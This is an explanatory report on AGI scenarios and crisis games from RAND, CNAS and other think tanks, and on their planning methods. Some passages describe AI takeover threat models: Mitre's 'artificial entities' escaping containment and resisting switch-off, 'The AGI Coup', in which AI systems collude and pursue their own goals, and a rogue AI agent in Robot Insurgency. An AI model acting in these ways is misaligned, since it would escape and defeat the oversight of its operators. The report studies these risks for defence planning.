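# National-security think-tank scenarios for AGI and frontier AI

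## What these scenarios are and who makes them

Since 2023, several defence and security think tanks, most of them American, have published scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any, or nearly any, intellectual task a human can. The scenarios describe worlds in which AGI exists or seems close. The think tanks use them to study how AGI would affect the balance of power between the United States and China, the risk of war, and a government's ability to protect its people. Some scenarios are essays of a few pages. Others are scripts for games in which officials and analysts play the president's senior advisers and argue about what to recommend.

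The intended readers are the small group of people in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the State Department, Congress and the White House who would have to act if something like these scenarios happened. That is much of the reason the scenarios contain many options, triggers and lists of things to prepare, and little about how the AI works.

### Forecasts, scenarios and tabletop exercises

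A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and by when. For example, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could automate all human tasks by 2047. With enough claims of this kind, you can score the people who made them for accuracy.

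Some scenarios are also forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative of the next few years with two alternative endings. Their stated goal is predictive accuracy, so readers can fairly judge the scenario against events. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates.

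Security planners usually use "scenario" to mean a possible future described in order to test plans, with no claim that it is the most likely one. Several scenarios that cover different outcomes of the same question make a scenario set. For example, *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six "critical uncertainties", important factors that nobody can predict, in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. It deliberately leaves out new government policy so that officials can test policies against each future.

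Pavel and colleagues moved further away from forecasting. They chose futures for the size of their effects rather than their probability, and included some they call perhaps unlikely. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes a simpler approach. Its author, Jacob Stokes, stipulates a world where AGI is imminent or already here, without judging whether or when it will arrive. Believing that AGI is fifty years away doesn't refute an argument of this form, but the argument gives someone who believes that no reason to worry sooner.

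A tabletop exercise is a discussion game in which participants play decision-makers facing a scripted crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the version RAND uses for AGI, in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and a facilitator leads the discussion. The situation then changes, usually for the worse, and the group discusses what to do next. In many sessions the players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the US National Security Council that prepares recommendations for the president. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts turn the notes from several sessions into an after-action report, the published account of what participants discussed and recommended. RAND's staff use "game" and "exercise" interchangeably.

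The players respond to the situation described in the scenario, and the game produces a record of the questions they asked, the facts they lacked and the tools they wished they had. This record is weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do, since a different dozen people might well choose differently, and it is no evidence that the crisis will occur. Smith and colleagues seem right to make the narrower claim that a game helps when nobody yet knows which factors in a problem matter or how they connect.

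Planners can't simply estimate probabilities and plan for the likeliest case when informed people disagree widely about the odds. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. It is worth buying only if the chance of the loss is above 1 percent. If informed people put that chance anywhere from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, with no good way to settle the matter, the expected saving is somewhere between $100 million and $10 billion, and planners can't calculate whether to buy. RAND researchers call this condition deep uncertainty. They usually advise looking for plans that hold up tolerably in many futures rather than the best plan for one.

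That search produces two kinds of action. A no-regret option is worth taking in every scenario considered. Players in one RAND game classed stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure as no-regret, because they would want them whoever the attacker was. A hedge limits the loss if the future differs from the one planned for, but the money spent on it may be wasted.

Assumption-based planning, an older RAND technique, starts with an existing plan. The analyst finds the assumptions the plan rests on and prepares for their failure. For each weak assumption, the analyst looks for a signpost, an observable event showing that the assumption is failing or that a particular scenario is becoming more likely. Pavel and colleagues say they drew on this method for their AGI futures. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who, writing about Pearl Harbor in 1962, described a tendency "to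 confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

Smith and colleagues give another reason for using scenarios, based on how government makes policy. They doubt that Washington will deal with AGI mainly through laws and policies adopted beforehand. They expect policy to form in response to particular incidents, so the useful preparation is a playbook, a response plan written before the crisis. Writing one requires a crisis to plan for, which can be fictional.

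An official who receives eight scenarios without probabilities still has only one budget, so someone has to guess which scenario deserves the money. Without estimates from the analysts, that choice may depend on which scenario is written most vividly.

### The organisations

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that grew out of a US Army Air Forces project in the 1940s and still does much of its work for the Pentagon. It has written scenarios and run crisis games since the early Cold War. Most of its AGI work now takes place in its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, whose staff have run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. For the four sessions that Smith and colleagues describe, RAND invited people from the departments of War (the former Department of Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies.

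The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded in 2007, is a smaller Washington think tank whose staff often move into and out of senior government posts. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project aims to inform government decisions on AI and draws on the think tank's defence, technology, Asia and economics programmes. Stokes, for instance, is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific programme and has also written on Taiwan and on Chinese nuclear decision-making.

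The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, was founded in 1962 and covers most of foreign and defence policy. Defence planners and congressional staff know it well for its wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. CSIS addresses AI largely through games and studies about wider military and diplomatic questions.

The Atlantic Council was founded in 1961 to support NATO, and its readers include European governments, NATO officials, the White House and the Pentagon. Its Scowcroft Center regularly surveys strategists and foresight specialists about the decade ahead, and AI is one of many subjects covered.

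None of the four is a government agency. All of them rely on outside funding, some from governments and some from companies or philanthropists.

### What counts as AGI

The reports use the term AGI with slightly different meanings. Pavel and colleagues define it as AI "capable of performing any intellectual task that humans can perform". CNAS defines it as AI that reaches human levels of performance on "a wide variety of tasks". In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, Mitre (2025) refers to "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence" across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

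CNAS's "a wide variety" is a much looser test than Pavel and colleagues' "any". Suppose a system could write software, prove theorems and draft legal briefs as well as a professional, but failed at some ordinary judgement that a competent clerk makes every day. It might already count as AGI under CNAS's wording, but it would not under Pavel and colleagues', and might not for years. The difference matters in practice at the end of 2026, because people can reasonably argue that the best current models meet the looser test.

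The other gap is between human-level and superhuman AI. A machine that equals a capable engineer is valuable mainly because you can run many copies of it. A machine far better than any engineer might discover things no human team would, and most discussion of sudden decisive weapons depends on something like that. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions of AGI require only human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others depend on how quickly the system could go on to reach superhuman levels. Pavel and colleagues use a separate term, artificial superintelligence, for machines that far outperform humans in every field.

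Military interest in AGI predates today's AI companies. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces an early definition to 1997, in writing on international security. That definition covered systems that could replace human intelligence at almost any stage of industrial or military work. OpenAI's 2018 charter left out military work and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

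Pavel and colleagues more or less set aside the definition of AGI, saying they are interested in the effects of very capable AI. But *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on games in which the definition changed the advice. How much time players thought the United States had to respond depended on what they took AGI to be.

There may also be no clear moment at which AGI arrives. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold unknown and "potentially unknowable", and Stokes allows that AGI's emergence might be neither discrete nor observable. This is hard to reconcile with scenarios in which one country has AGI and another does not, or with a series of games called "Day After AGI". RAND partly avoids the problem by varying the level of AI between games, so that some of the crises require only a better version of today's AI.

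### Mitre and Predd's five problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, and his colleague Joel Predd published a short paper. Mitre drew on it for his Senate testimony of 25 March, which has the same title. He asked the senators what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. He then went through five problems.

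"Wonder weapons" are sudden, decisive military capabilities. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could strike first and leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", after the Cold War phrase for a nuclear attack that destroys the other side's weapons before they can be used. If such a thing is possible, whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting first-mover advantage.

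"Systemic shifts" are slower. AGI might change what makes a country strong, for example by favouring large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones, or forces that hide over forces that seek. Being first matters less here, and Mitre cites the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well has counted for more than inventing it. This is in tension with the wonder-weapon argument. Mitre does not choose between the two, though a government that believed only one would spend its money quite differently depending on which one it believed.

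"Empowered nonexperts" are people who could not build a dangerous weapon today, such as a pathogen or destructive malware, but might if an AI patiently taught them as a "malicious mentor". Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it, but argues that technology is also lowering the practical barriers, partly because AI agents can carry out some of the steps.

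"Artificial entities" are AI systems with enough autonomy to count as actors. An AI with advanced programming skills might escape the computers meant to contain it and operate across the internet, pursuing aims its makers never intended. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot easily be stopped. According to Mitre, a machine pursuing an objective has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

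The last problem, "instability", doesn't require AGI to exist. If leaders believe that AGI is close and that the first to have it will dominate, they may build up arms or even attack before a rival gets there. They could do this even if they are wrong about the technology or the rival.

*Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), the research firm NSI's summary of a talk Mitre gave that June, records a warning that progress on one of the five problems could worsen another. For example, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would create the kind of fear among rivals that leads to instability. Spreading powerful AI widely, so that one's own army and industry adopt it quickly, could also put it within reach of malicious nonexperts.

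Mitre offered the five problems to the Senate as a checklist for judging the coming National Defense Strategy, and RAND's staff have used them as a common vocabulary. Several of the later games closely match an item on the list. One has a Chinese crash programme for AGI, another has rogue AI agents, and a third has an AI-designed virus. The games about mass unemployment fit less well, because Mitre's list concerns power between states and threats from outside the law, and has no obvious place for a country whose economy stops working for most of its citizens.

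### The main works, 2023 to November 2026

- 3 November 2023: *AI and Geopolitics*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, with four scenarios that differ in who controls AI development.
- June 2024: *Catalyzing Crisis*, a primer on AI catastrophes and national security from CNAS.
- February 2025: Mitre and Predd's paper on the five problems, from RAND.
- Spring 2025: the Canadian exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios*, which the think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office hosted together.
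- July 2025: RAND's eight AGI futures, by Pavel and colleagues.
- September 2025: *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.
- 14 October 2025: the first of the "Day After AGI" reports listed here, on the Two Moonshots game, by Predd and colleagues.
- 22 October 2025: the report on the Robot Insurgency game, by Smith and colleagues.
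- December 2025: Negele's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from RAND's European arm.
- 6 April 2026: the report on the Viral Uplift game, *Infinite Potential*, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues.
- 27 April 2026: *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by Frelinger and Mueller, a RAND proposal for avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI.
- 2026: Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory model of the race, also from RAND.
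- 27 August 2026: Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, from CNAS.
- 16 November 2026: RAND's report on 26 games about economic and social disruption, *Infinite Potential*, by Sytsma and colleagues.

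## Building futures from variables: RAND's eight AGI scenarios

Pavel and colleagues built their eight AGI futures by crossing the variable they thought mattered most, how many actors develop AGI, with four possible outcomes for American power. They then wrote a short story for each combination. Defence planners often make scenarios this way. The choice of variables determines much of what readers can find in the stories, so it matters how RAND made that choice.

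### From literature search to final draft

The seven authors started by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "geopolitics and AI" and "AI forecasting". They found little theory, so they also read statements by companies, journalists and technologists. They drafted scenarios from this material and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. For the interviews, they looked for prominent commentators, especially people who had written about both AI and geopolitics. The interviews were confidential and semi-structured, so the interviewer had a list of questions but let the conversation move beyond it.

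The drafts differed considerably from the published set because they sorted futures by whether anyone managed to govern AGI. In "New Renaissance", humans keep AGI in check and science flourishes. In "The Corked Bottle", governments judge the risks too great and stop development. In the remaining drafts, governance fails and power passes to the AI systems themselves, to one country or alliance, or to nonstate actors in a fragmented "neomedieval" world. Interviewers asked which of these futures was most likely, which was preferable and what was missing. They also asked what would happen if companies led while Washington struggled to keep up, or if the US government took over the computing power needed to train AI.

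Appendix A of the report summarises the answers. Interviewees repeatedly raised centralisation, and many thought a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern than one with many, where untrustworthy people would get hold of the technology. Some wanted international cooperation through a "CERN for AI", a single multilateral laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, while others wanted the United States to keep a permanent lead with a few trusted partners. They agreed that existing regulations and institutions were poorly placed to deal with AGI, and virtually all of them feared that society would not cope well even with an AGI that behaved as intended. The appendix uses words like "many" and "some" instead of giving counts. It also omits which draft the interviewees thought most likely, although the interviewers had asked.

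The authors then rebuilt the set around centralisation. They also increased the number of outcomes to four, because interviewees disliked a choice between America "winning" and "losing". Only The Corked Bottle kept its name, though its plot changed. The interviews therefore give some support to the choice of axes, but they didn't test the eight final stories, which didn't exist yet.

### The eight cells

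The centralisation axis runs from a single actor or small coalition developing AGI to many actors being able to develop it. High costs and strict controls on chips push towards centralisation, while cheap training, theft and open release push away from it. The other axis measures how each side's power changes from before AGI to after.

| | The United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
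|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | 2. Cold War 2 | 3. The Wild Frontier | 4. The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | 5. The New '90s | 6. Authoritarian Advantage | 7. The AGI Coup | 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing |

1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads. Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, and its defensive uses keep pace with its offensive ones. The United States pulls ahead because its firms, universities and armed forces adopt AGI quickly, while it and its allies keep advanced chips from their rivals.
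2. Cold War 2. The United States and China build roughly equal AGI, although each tries to starve the other of the means. The United States loses the clear economic and military edge it used to have. The rivalry leaves little room for cooperation on safety.
3. The Wild Frontier. AGI turns out to be cheap, or developers release their models openly, or thieves copy them. Companies, criminals and political radicals then have systems as good as a government's. States wear themselves out responding, and some of the systems malfunction dangerously.
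4. The Corked Bottle. An AI accident, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty with international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China both sign. Both also go on developing AGI outside its terms, more slowly, and watch each other for signs of cheating.
5. The New '90s. American companies build AGI in close partnership with a government that controls its development directly. Everyone else is more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it, which leaves the United States about as dominant as it was after the Cold War.
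6. Authoritarian Advantage. AGI suits governments that can watch their citizens closely and manage disruption from the centre. China puts it to use across its society and sells surveillance technology to Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Unemployment, disinformation and unrest meanwhile turn the United States inward.
7. The AGI Coup. A few companies rush out AGI with weak safeguards, and armies and businesses come to depend on it. The systems coordinate with one another, pursue goals of their own and become too essential to switch off.
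8. Mushroom Cloud Computing. China watches the American lead in AI grow and fears permanent decline. It takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, much as Japan attacked Pearl Harbor when US sanctions were squeezing its economy. The conflict could then spiral out of control.

After each story, Pavel and colleagues list the assumptions it needs, and these lists are more useful than the stories. In the first scenario, they assume that leading in AI technology brings a geopolitical advantage, then concede that a "fast follower" might do just as well. In Authoritarian Advantage, they suggest that AGI could solve an old problem for dictators, whose subordinates tell them what they want to hear, because an AGI adviser would be loyal and presumably truthful. This assumes that China has solved the control problem that defeats everyone in The AGI Coup, but the list leaves that assumption out.

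### Assumption-based planning, from the manual

RAND devised assumption-based planning around 1990 for the US Army, which had been planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends. That was reasonable while the Soviet Union was the obvious enemy, but much less so after the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps.

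Planners begin by finding the assumptions under an existing plan. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if that assumption were false. In the Army's case RAND found 23 assumptions, eight of which nobody had written down. One of those eight was that American long-range weapons would work against the enemy, and much of the doctrine would have failed without it. The assumption that "the Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" was not important, since the Army would operate in much the same way if it fought alone.

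The next step is to identify which important assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false within the period the plan covers. To find such events, RAND asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job had become. Their questions, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, showed what they thought might change.

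The planners then choose signposts for each vulnerable assumption. These should be unambiguous and hard to fake, which is difficult to achieve in politics. For example, if the United Nations stepped into one conflict in place of the United States, that would hardly prove the UN had become the world's policeman, so planners have to judge how many such cases would be enough.

The last two steps produce shaping actions and hedging actions. A shaping action is meant to keep an assumption true, or sometimes to make it fail when failure would be welcome. A hedging action prepares for an assumption's failure but does nothing to prevent it. Dewar and colleagues give the example of moving the barbecue under the eaves on the morning of a picnic, which protects the hot dogs if it rains but doesn't make rain less likely.

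They take a more serious example from Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract North Atlantic gas. The project depended on gas prices staying high. Shell's planners saw that prices could fall if relations with Moscow improved and the Europeans dropped an informal limit on Soviet gas. They worked out what Soviet reform would look like and listed who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell cut the cost of the platform and declined to buy other oil companies at the high prices of the time. When oil prices later collapsed, Shell bought reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier.

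Planners can't do everything at once, so they also compare how much warning a signpost will give with how long an action takes. If a hedge takes three years and the signpost will give only six months' warning, the work has to start now.

### The New '90s as a plan

The method requires a plan, and The New '90s is only a story, so suppose that Washington adopts it as policy. The plan is to stay more than a year ahead in AGI, keep development under government control, and decide who else may use the results. Pavel and colleagues supply the assumptions for the first step. One is that AI favours attackers, for instance because it finds security flaws much more readily than it fixes them, which gives the government its reason for taking control. The others are that the United States depends little on other countries, that it can keep AGI from its rivals, that AGI behaves as its makers intend, and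 that AGI doesn't undermine the legitimacy of the state. All of these are important, because the plan would need serious changes if any were false.

This example illustrates the other four steps with a planning period of five years. The assumption about keeping AGI from rivals looks vulnerable. The authors give several possible reasons for the American lead: export controls deny China enough computing power, security at the laboratories prevents theft, or foreign developers fail to find a method that needs fewer chips. Any one of these may be enough for a story, but a plan probably needs all three, because a rival that steals a finished model has closed most of the gap even if export controls work well (though it still needs chips to run the model widely). If each barrier had an 80 percent chance of holding for five years, independently of the others, the chance of all three holding would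 be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

The assumption of self-reliance looks even weaker. In their first scenario, the same authors point out that the United States doesn't control the semiconductor supply chain alone and needs its allies' help to deny chips to anyone.

A signpost for the lead might be a foreign laboratory matching an American model within six months while using far less computing power. The laboratory's own announcement would be poor evidence, since the laboratory might have reasons to understate how many chips it used. It would be better if outsiders could test the model and repeat the training with the stated amount of computing power. One such case might still be luck, but three in a year probably would not be.

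Shaping actions would include tighter security at American laboratories and closer work with allies on chip controls. For hedging, planners have to imagine that the lead is already lost and a rival has an AI that finds software flaws faster than anyone can fix them. In that case, the government would want to have already repaired the software in power grids and hospitals. The repairs could easily take the whole five years, and if so, they would have to begin while the plan still seemed to be succeeding.

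A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, when you should stand your ground and look fierce because backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. Similarly, a government that openly prepared for losing its lead might find it harder to persuade allies to keep supporting chip controls.

Pavel and colleagues take the first step and part of the second. They say what some assumptions depend on and occasionally what would follow if one failed, but they set no planning period and don't separate fragile assumptions from solid ones. They mention using the method to find signposts, but none of the eight scenarios lists any. Actions that would be shaping actions in a plan, such as export controls, appear in The New '90s as causes of the good outcome, and they offer no hedges.

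Some of this is defensible, since RAND's authors claim only to have drawn inspiration from the method, and Dewar and colleagues, who invented it, allow planners to stop early when the aim is to get leaders thinking. But Dewar and colleagues also tried the method on an Army list of desirable equipment drawn up without regard to cost, and they learned very little, because a list that makes no trade-offs reveals few of the assumptions behind it. The eight scenarios have a similar weakness. They aren't based on a plan, so it is hard to say what an official should do differently when an assumption fails.

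The scenarios also depart from the manual by changing many things at once. Dewar and colleagues advise building each imagined world around a single failed assumption. With ten assumptions, that means ten worlds, whereas covering every combination of failures would take 1,023 (2^*M* − 1 for *M* assumptions). Keeping the failures separate also lets planners see which action goes with which failure. RAND's first and fifth scenarios differ in the number of leading actors, the balance between attack and defence, the role of government and the need for allies. A reader who prefers one of these worlds can't tell which of the differences makes it better.

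### Decision-making under deep uncertainty

Pavel and colleagues say that their preference for high-impact futures comes from another RAND tradition, decision-making under deep uncertainty. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) say that deep uncertainty includes disagreement about the odds and about which model best connects actions to consequences. RAND's main method for such cases is robust decision making. Analysts run a computer model of a plan hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, then look for what the failures have in common.

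Lempert and colleagues give the example of a water agency in southern California whose 2005 plan ignored climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 possible futures and found that in 120 of them it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency expected. The bad cases occurred when three of the six uncertain factors combined: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. The agency could then look for remedies. Checking supply against demand every five years, and adjusting when the gap grew too large, cut the bad cases to about 30, and some further improvements cut them to 25.

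The method has also been useful in politics. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would otherwise pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. Congress renewed it after RAND varied 17 assumptions, including this one, and found that the guarantee would probably save money if Congress would otherwise pay those owners almost anything.

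*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) counts assumption-based planning among the method's ingredients, and *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies RDM to the mix of munitions the military should buy. In all these cases, analysts identify the important scenarios at the end, by finding the groups of futures in which a particular plan fails. RAND's authors instead chose the AGI scenarios before the analysis because they judged them important.

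It is hard to blame RAND's AGI team for this, because nobody has a model of AGI and world politics worth running 200 times, and a computer would only have multiplied its guesses. Still, Lempert and colleagues warn that a few scenarios used to represent many futures "can appear arbitrary or biased", and the team has no large set of results to show a sceptic who thinks it picked the wrong eight.

### Causes, results and other designs

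In many scenario grids, both axes are causes, and the results follow from them. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) use three yes-or-no questions about causes: whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate later. The answers combine into eight worlds, the same number as RAND's, and the reader still has to work out who benefits in each.

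RAND's second axis is the outcome of each scenario. The set therefore includes every outcome the authors think officials care about, but each writer knew the ending and had to find a route to it. Pavel and colleagues say they designed the scenarios to demonstrate that centralisation is a crucial determinant of the outcome, but the grid can't show that it matters. Each of the four outcomes appears once in the upper row and once in the lower, so a scenario's row doesn't predict its outcome. The evidence for the claim comes from the interviewees, who called centralisation critical but not the only factor.

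RAND staff have changed their view on this. *AI and Geopolitics*, a 2023 paper by an overlapping team, said that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control because computing power was so widely available. Twenty months later, export controls on chips were one of RAND's main reasons for treating centralisation as something policy could change.

Working backward from a known ending is a recognised technique when people do it openly. In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute held a workshop on backcasting, in which participants start with a future they want and ask how it could have come about. The proceedings (RAND, 2025) describe the workshop as combining backcasting with lessons from history.

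Other groups start with many more variables. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began its AI scenarios with 25 parameters, which it says its team identified through several rounds of structured discussion. Using that many parameters can capture more of the world than two axes can, but it makes it harder for an outsider to see which combinations are missing. The Canadian report *AI National Security Scenarios* drew on a workshop whose participants were invited to comment on a draft, a check that RAND's interviews could not provide.

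### Trouble inside the cells

Pavel and colleagues admit that their axes are not independent. If training becomes cheap, more actors can build AGI and the United States will find it harder to dominate. Some cells are therefore much easier to reach than others, although the table gives them all equal boxes. The Corked Bottle scenario, for example, is in the row for several actors, but it works only if AGI stays expensive enough that few can build it.

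The lower row has a different problem. In The AGI Coup, several companies and states are racing, and no single developer leads. In Authoritarian Advantage, China leads in using AGI widely, and the deciding factor is that the technology happens to suit authoritarian governments. That could be true however many countries had AGI.

In two of the eight scenarios, AGI development is supposed to halt. The authors define this outcome as one where AGI never arrives "and, therefore, has no impact on geopolitics", although elsewhere they allow for a long delay. In The Corked Bottle, both powers keep building AGI in breach of the treaty. Mushroom Cloud Computing ends with a war looming, and the authors never describe AI development stopping. Both stories are worth telling, but neither shows officials what a real halt would look like or who would enforce it.

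The grid has no column for the United States and China both gaining on the rest of the world. Pavel and colleagues considered one but left it out because they thought such gains usually favour one side and so belong in the first two columns. This choice makes an even result look like a defeat in Cold War 2. Both powers have AGI and are transformed by it, yet the scenario counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States has lost its former edge. Countries in neither camp hardly appear, though they might lose the most in such a world.

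It is more surprising that the grid has no axis for social disruption. Nearly all the interviewees worried about it, and the authors list it among the critical factors in their conclusion. Yet it determines the outcome of only one scenario, Authoritarian Advantage, in which the United States suffers from the disruption and China copes with it. In none of the eight scenarios does the United States win the contest abroad while most Americans lose their livelihoods.

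The authors suspect that their choice of interviewees influenced the scenarios. They spoke mainly to AI experts, so the scenarios may overemphasize technical matters and miss anything these experts overlooked. Choosing prominent commentators probably made this worse, since they read and respond to one another. A labour economist or a specialist in Chinese domestic politics might have suggested different axes.

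### Impact without likelihood

The case for choosing high-impact futures is that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual for analysts, includes a similar exercise called "high-impact/low-probability analysis", for thinking through events they might otherwise dismiss. But analysts use that exercise to challenge an existing judgement about what is likely, and RAND's scenarios come with no such judgement.

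Even rough judgements of how likely each scenario is would help. Dewar and colleagues tell planners with too many vulnerable assumptions to narrow the list by risk, roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failure. Sullivan and Feldman, according to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, want policymakers to choose a base case and then test their policies against more dangerous ones. RAND's interviewers had already asked 26 people which future was most likely, so publishing the answers would have taken little effort, even though they concerned earlier drafts of the scenarios.

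The lack of likelihoods matters most in the conclusion. Pavel and colleagues say they make no specific policy recommendations, but their three implications for policymakers amount to recommendations: invest in American leadership in AI research and talent, build alliances around shared principles for governing AGI, and develop strong safety and alignment protocols. The safety recommendation has the best support, because an AGI that nobody can control would ruin even the scenarios that favour the United States.

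Investing in American leadership helps in the first and fifth scenarios, but in the eighth, China turns to force because the American lead is growing. Whether the investment is wise depends on its benefits and on how likely that reaction is, and the paper estimates neither.

With signposts, an official could at least tell which of these futures was approaching. RAND's later crisis games partly provide them, since Predd and colleagues treat each crisis both as an emergency and as a signpost on the path to a future transformed by AI.

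## Putting officials in a simulated crisis: RAND's "Day After AGI" games

In its crisis games, RAND puts about a dozen players in a single week of crisis and asks what they would tell the president, so they don't have to guess which of eight futures is coming. RAND calls the sessions "Day After AGI" exercises and runs them under the name Infinite Potential, which is why most of the reports on them share a title.

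### How a session works

RAND chooses players for their careers and knowledge, and they don't prepare beforehand. In the sessions modelled on the Principals Committee, the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and each player takes a cabinet-level seat. Players do little acting, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). A player in the Treasury's seat speaks for the Treasury's interests, but doesn't have to imitate the current secretary or stick to the department's line. The players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, then agree on a recommendation if they can.

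The crisis unfolds in two turns. After the second, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first-turn decisions with hindsight. In some sessions, the players also return to the time before the crisis and discuss what could have prevented it or made it less severe.

This step back in time comes from RAND's earlier "Day After" exercises. RAND developed them in the early 1990s for crises involving nuclear weapons and soon adapted them to cyberattacks. Players dealt with a future crisis and its aftermath, then returned to the present to decide what the government should do now.

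The AGI games are usually set 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND tells players to assume that politics, alliances and the known weaknesses of computer systems are much the same as today, unless the script says otherwise. This leaves less to explain, but it creates a slightly odd world in which AI has become much better at attacking and nobody has used it to improve the defences. The scripts may therefore make the United States look more exposed than it would be.

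Notetakers listen for issues, capabilities and playbooks. An issue is a judgement that the recommendation depends on, such as who launched an attack. A capability is something the players wish the government had, such as a way to switch off one type of robot. Notetakers also record needs that players only imply. If a group argues for ten minutes about which power stations to disconnect, the notes might list a ranking of power stations as something the government needs.

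RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat each game with different people. By October 2025, its staff had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, one of the researchers behind the games. He put the total at more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per session. RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

The published reports cover six runs of Two Moonshots, four of Robot Insurgency, six of Cyber Surprise, ten of Viral Uplift, and 26 games about the economy and society. The total is also 52, but this is a coincidence, because some of the 26 games took place in 2026. If "hundreds" means at least 200, RAND has published findings from at most about a quarter of its games.

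### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The game opens with a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible.

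All four groups spent time on that question because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If China had launched the attack, players called it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States would need a broad international coalition, and players wanted China in it. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, a program acting outside anyone's control, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

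The players saw that these responses excluded one another. It would be very hard to mobilise quickly against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation on a rogue AI. Chinese officials who saw American ships approaching would have good reason to treat a request for access to their networks as a trick. Wrongly trusting China could be just as bad. If Washington shared details of its network defences and China turned out to be the attacker, Washington would have helped it plan its next strike.

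This seems like a strong reason to wait for better evidence, but the players also feared more attacks. They said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive.

They looked for no-regret options, meaning ones that would make sense whoever the attacker was. Besides stronger cyberdefences, they named isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The planning fits the no-regret label better than the isolation does, because disconnecting a data centre that turned out to be clean would disrupt the hospitals and banks that used it. The players asked for estimates of the wider social and economic damage their emergency measures would do.

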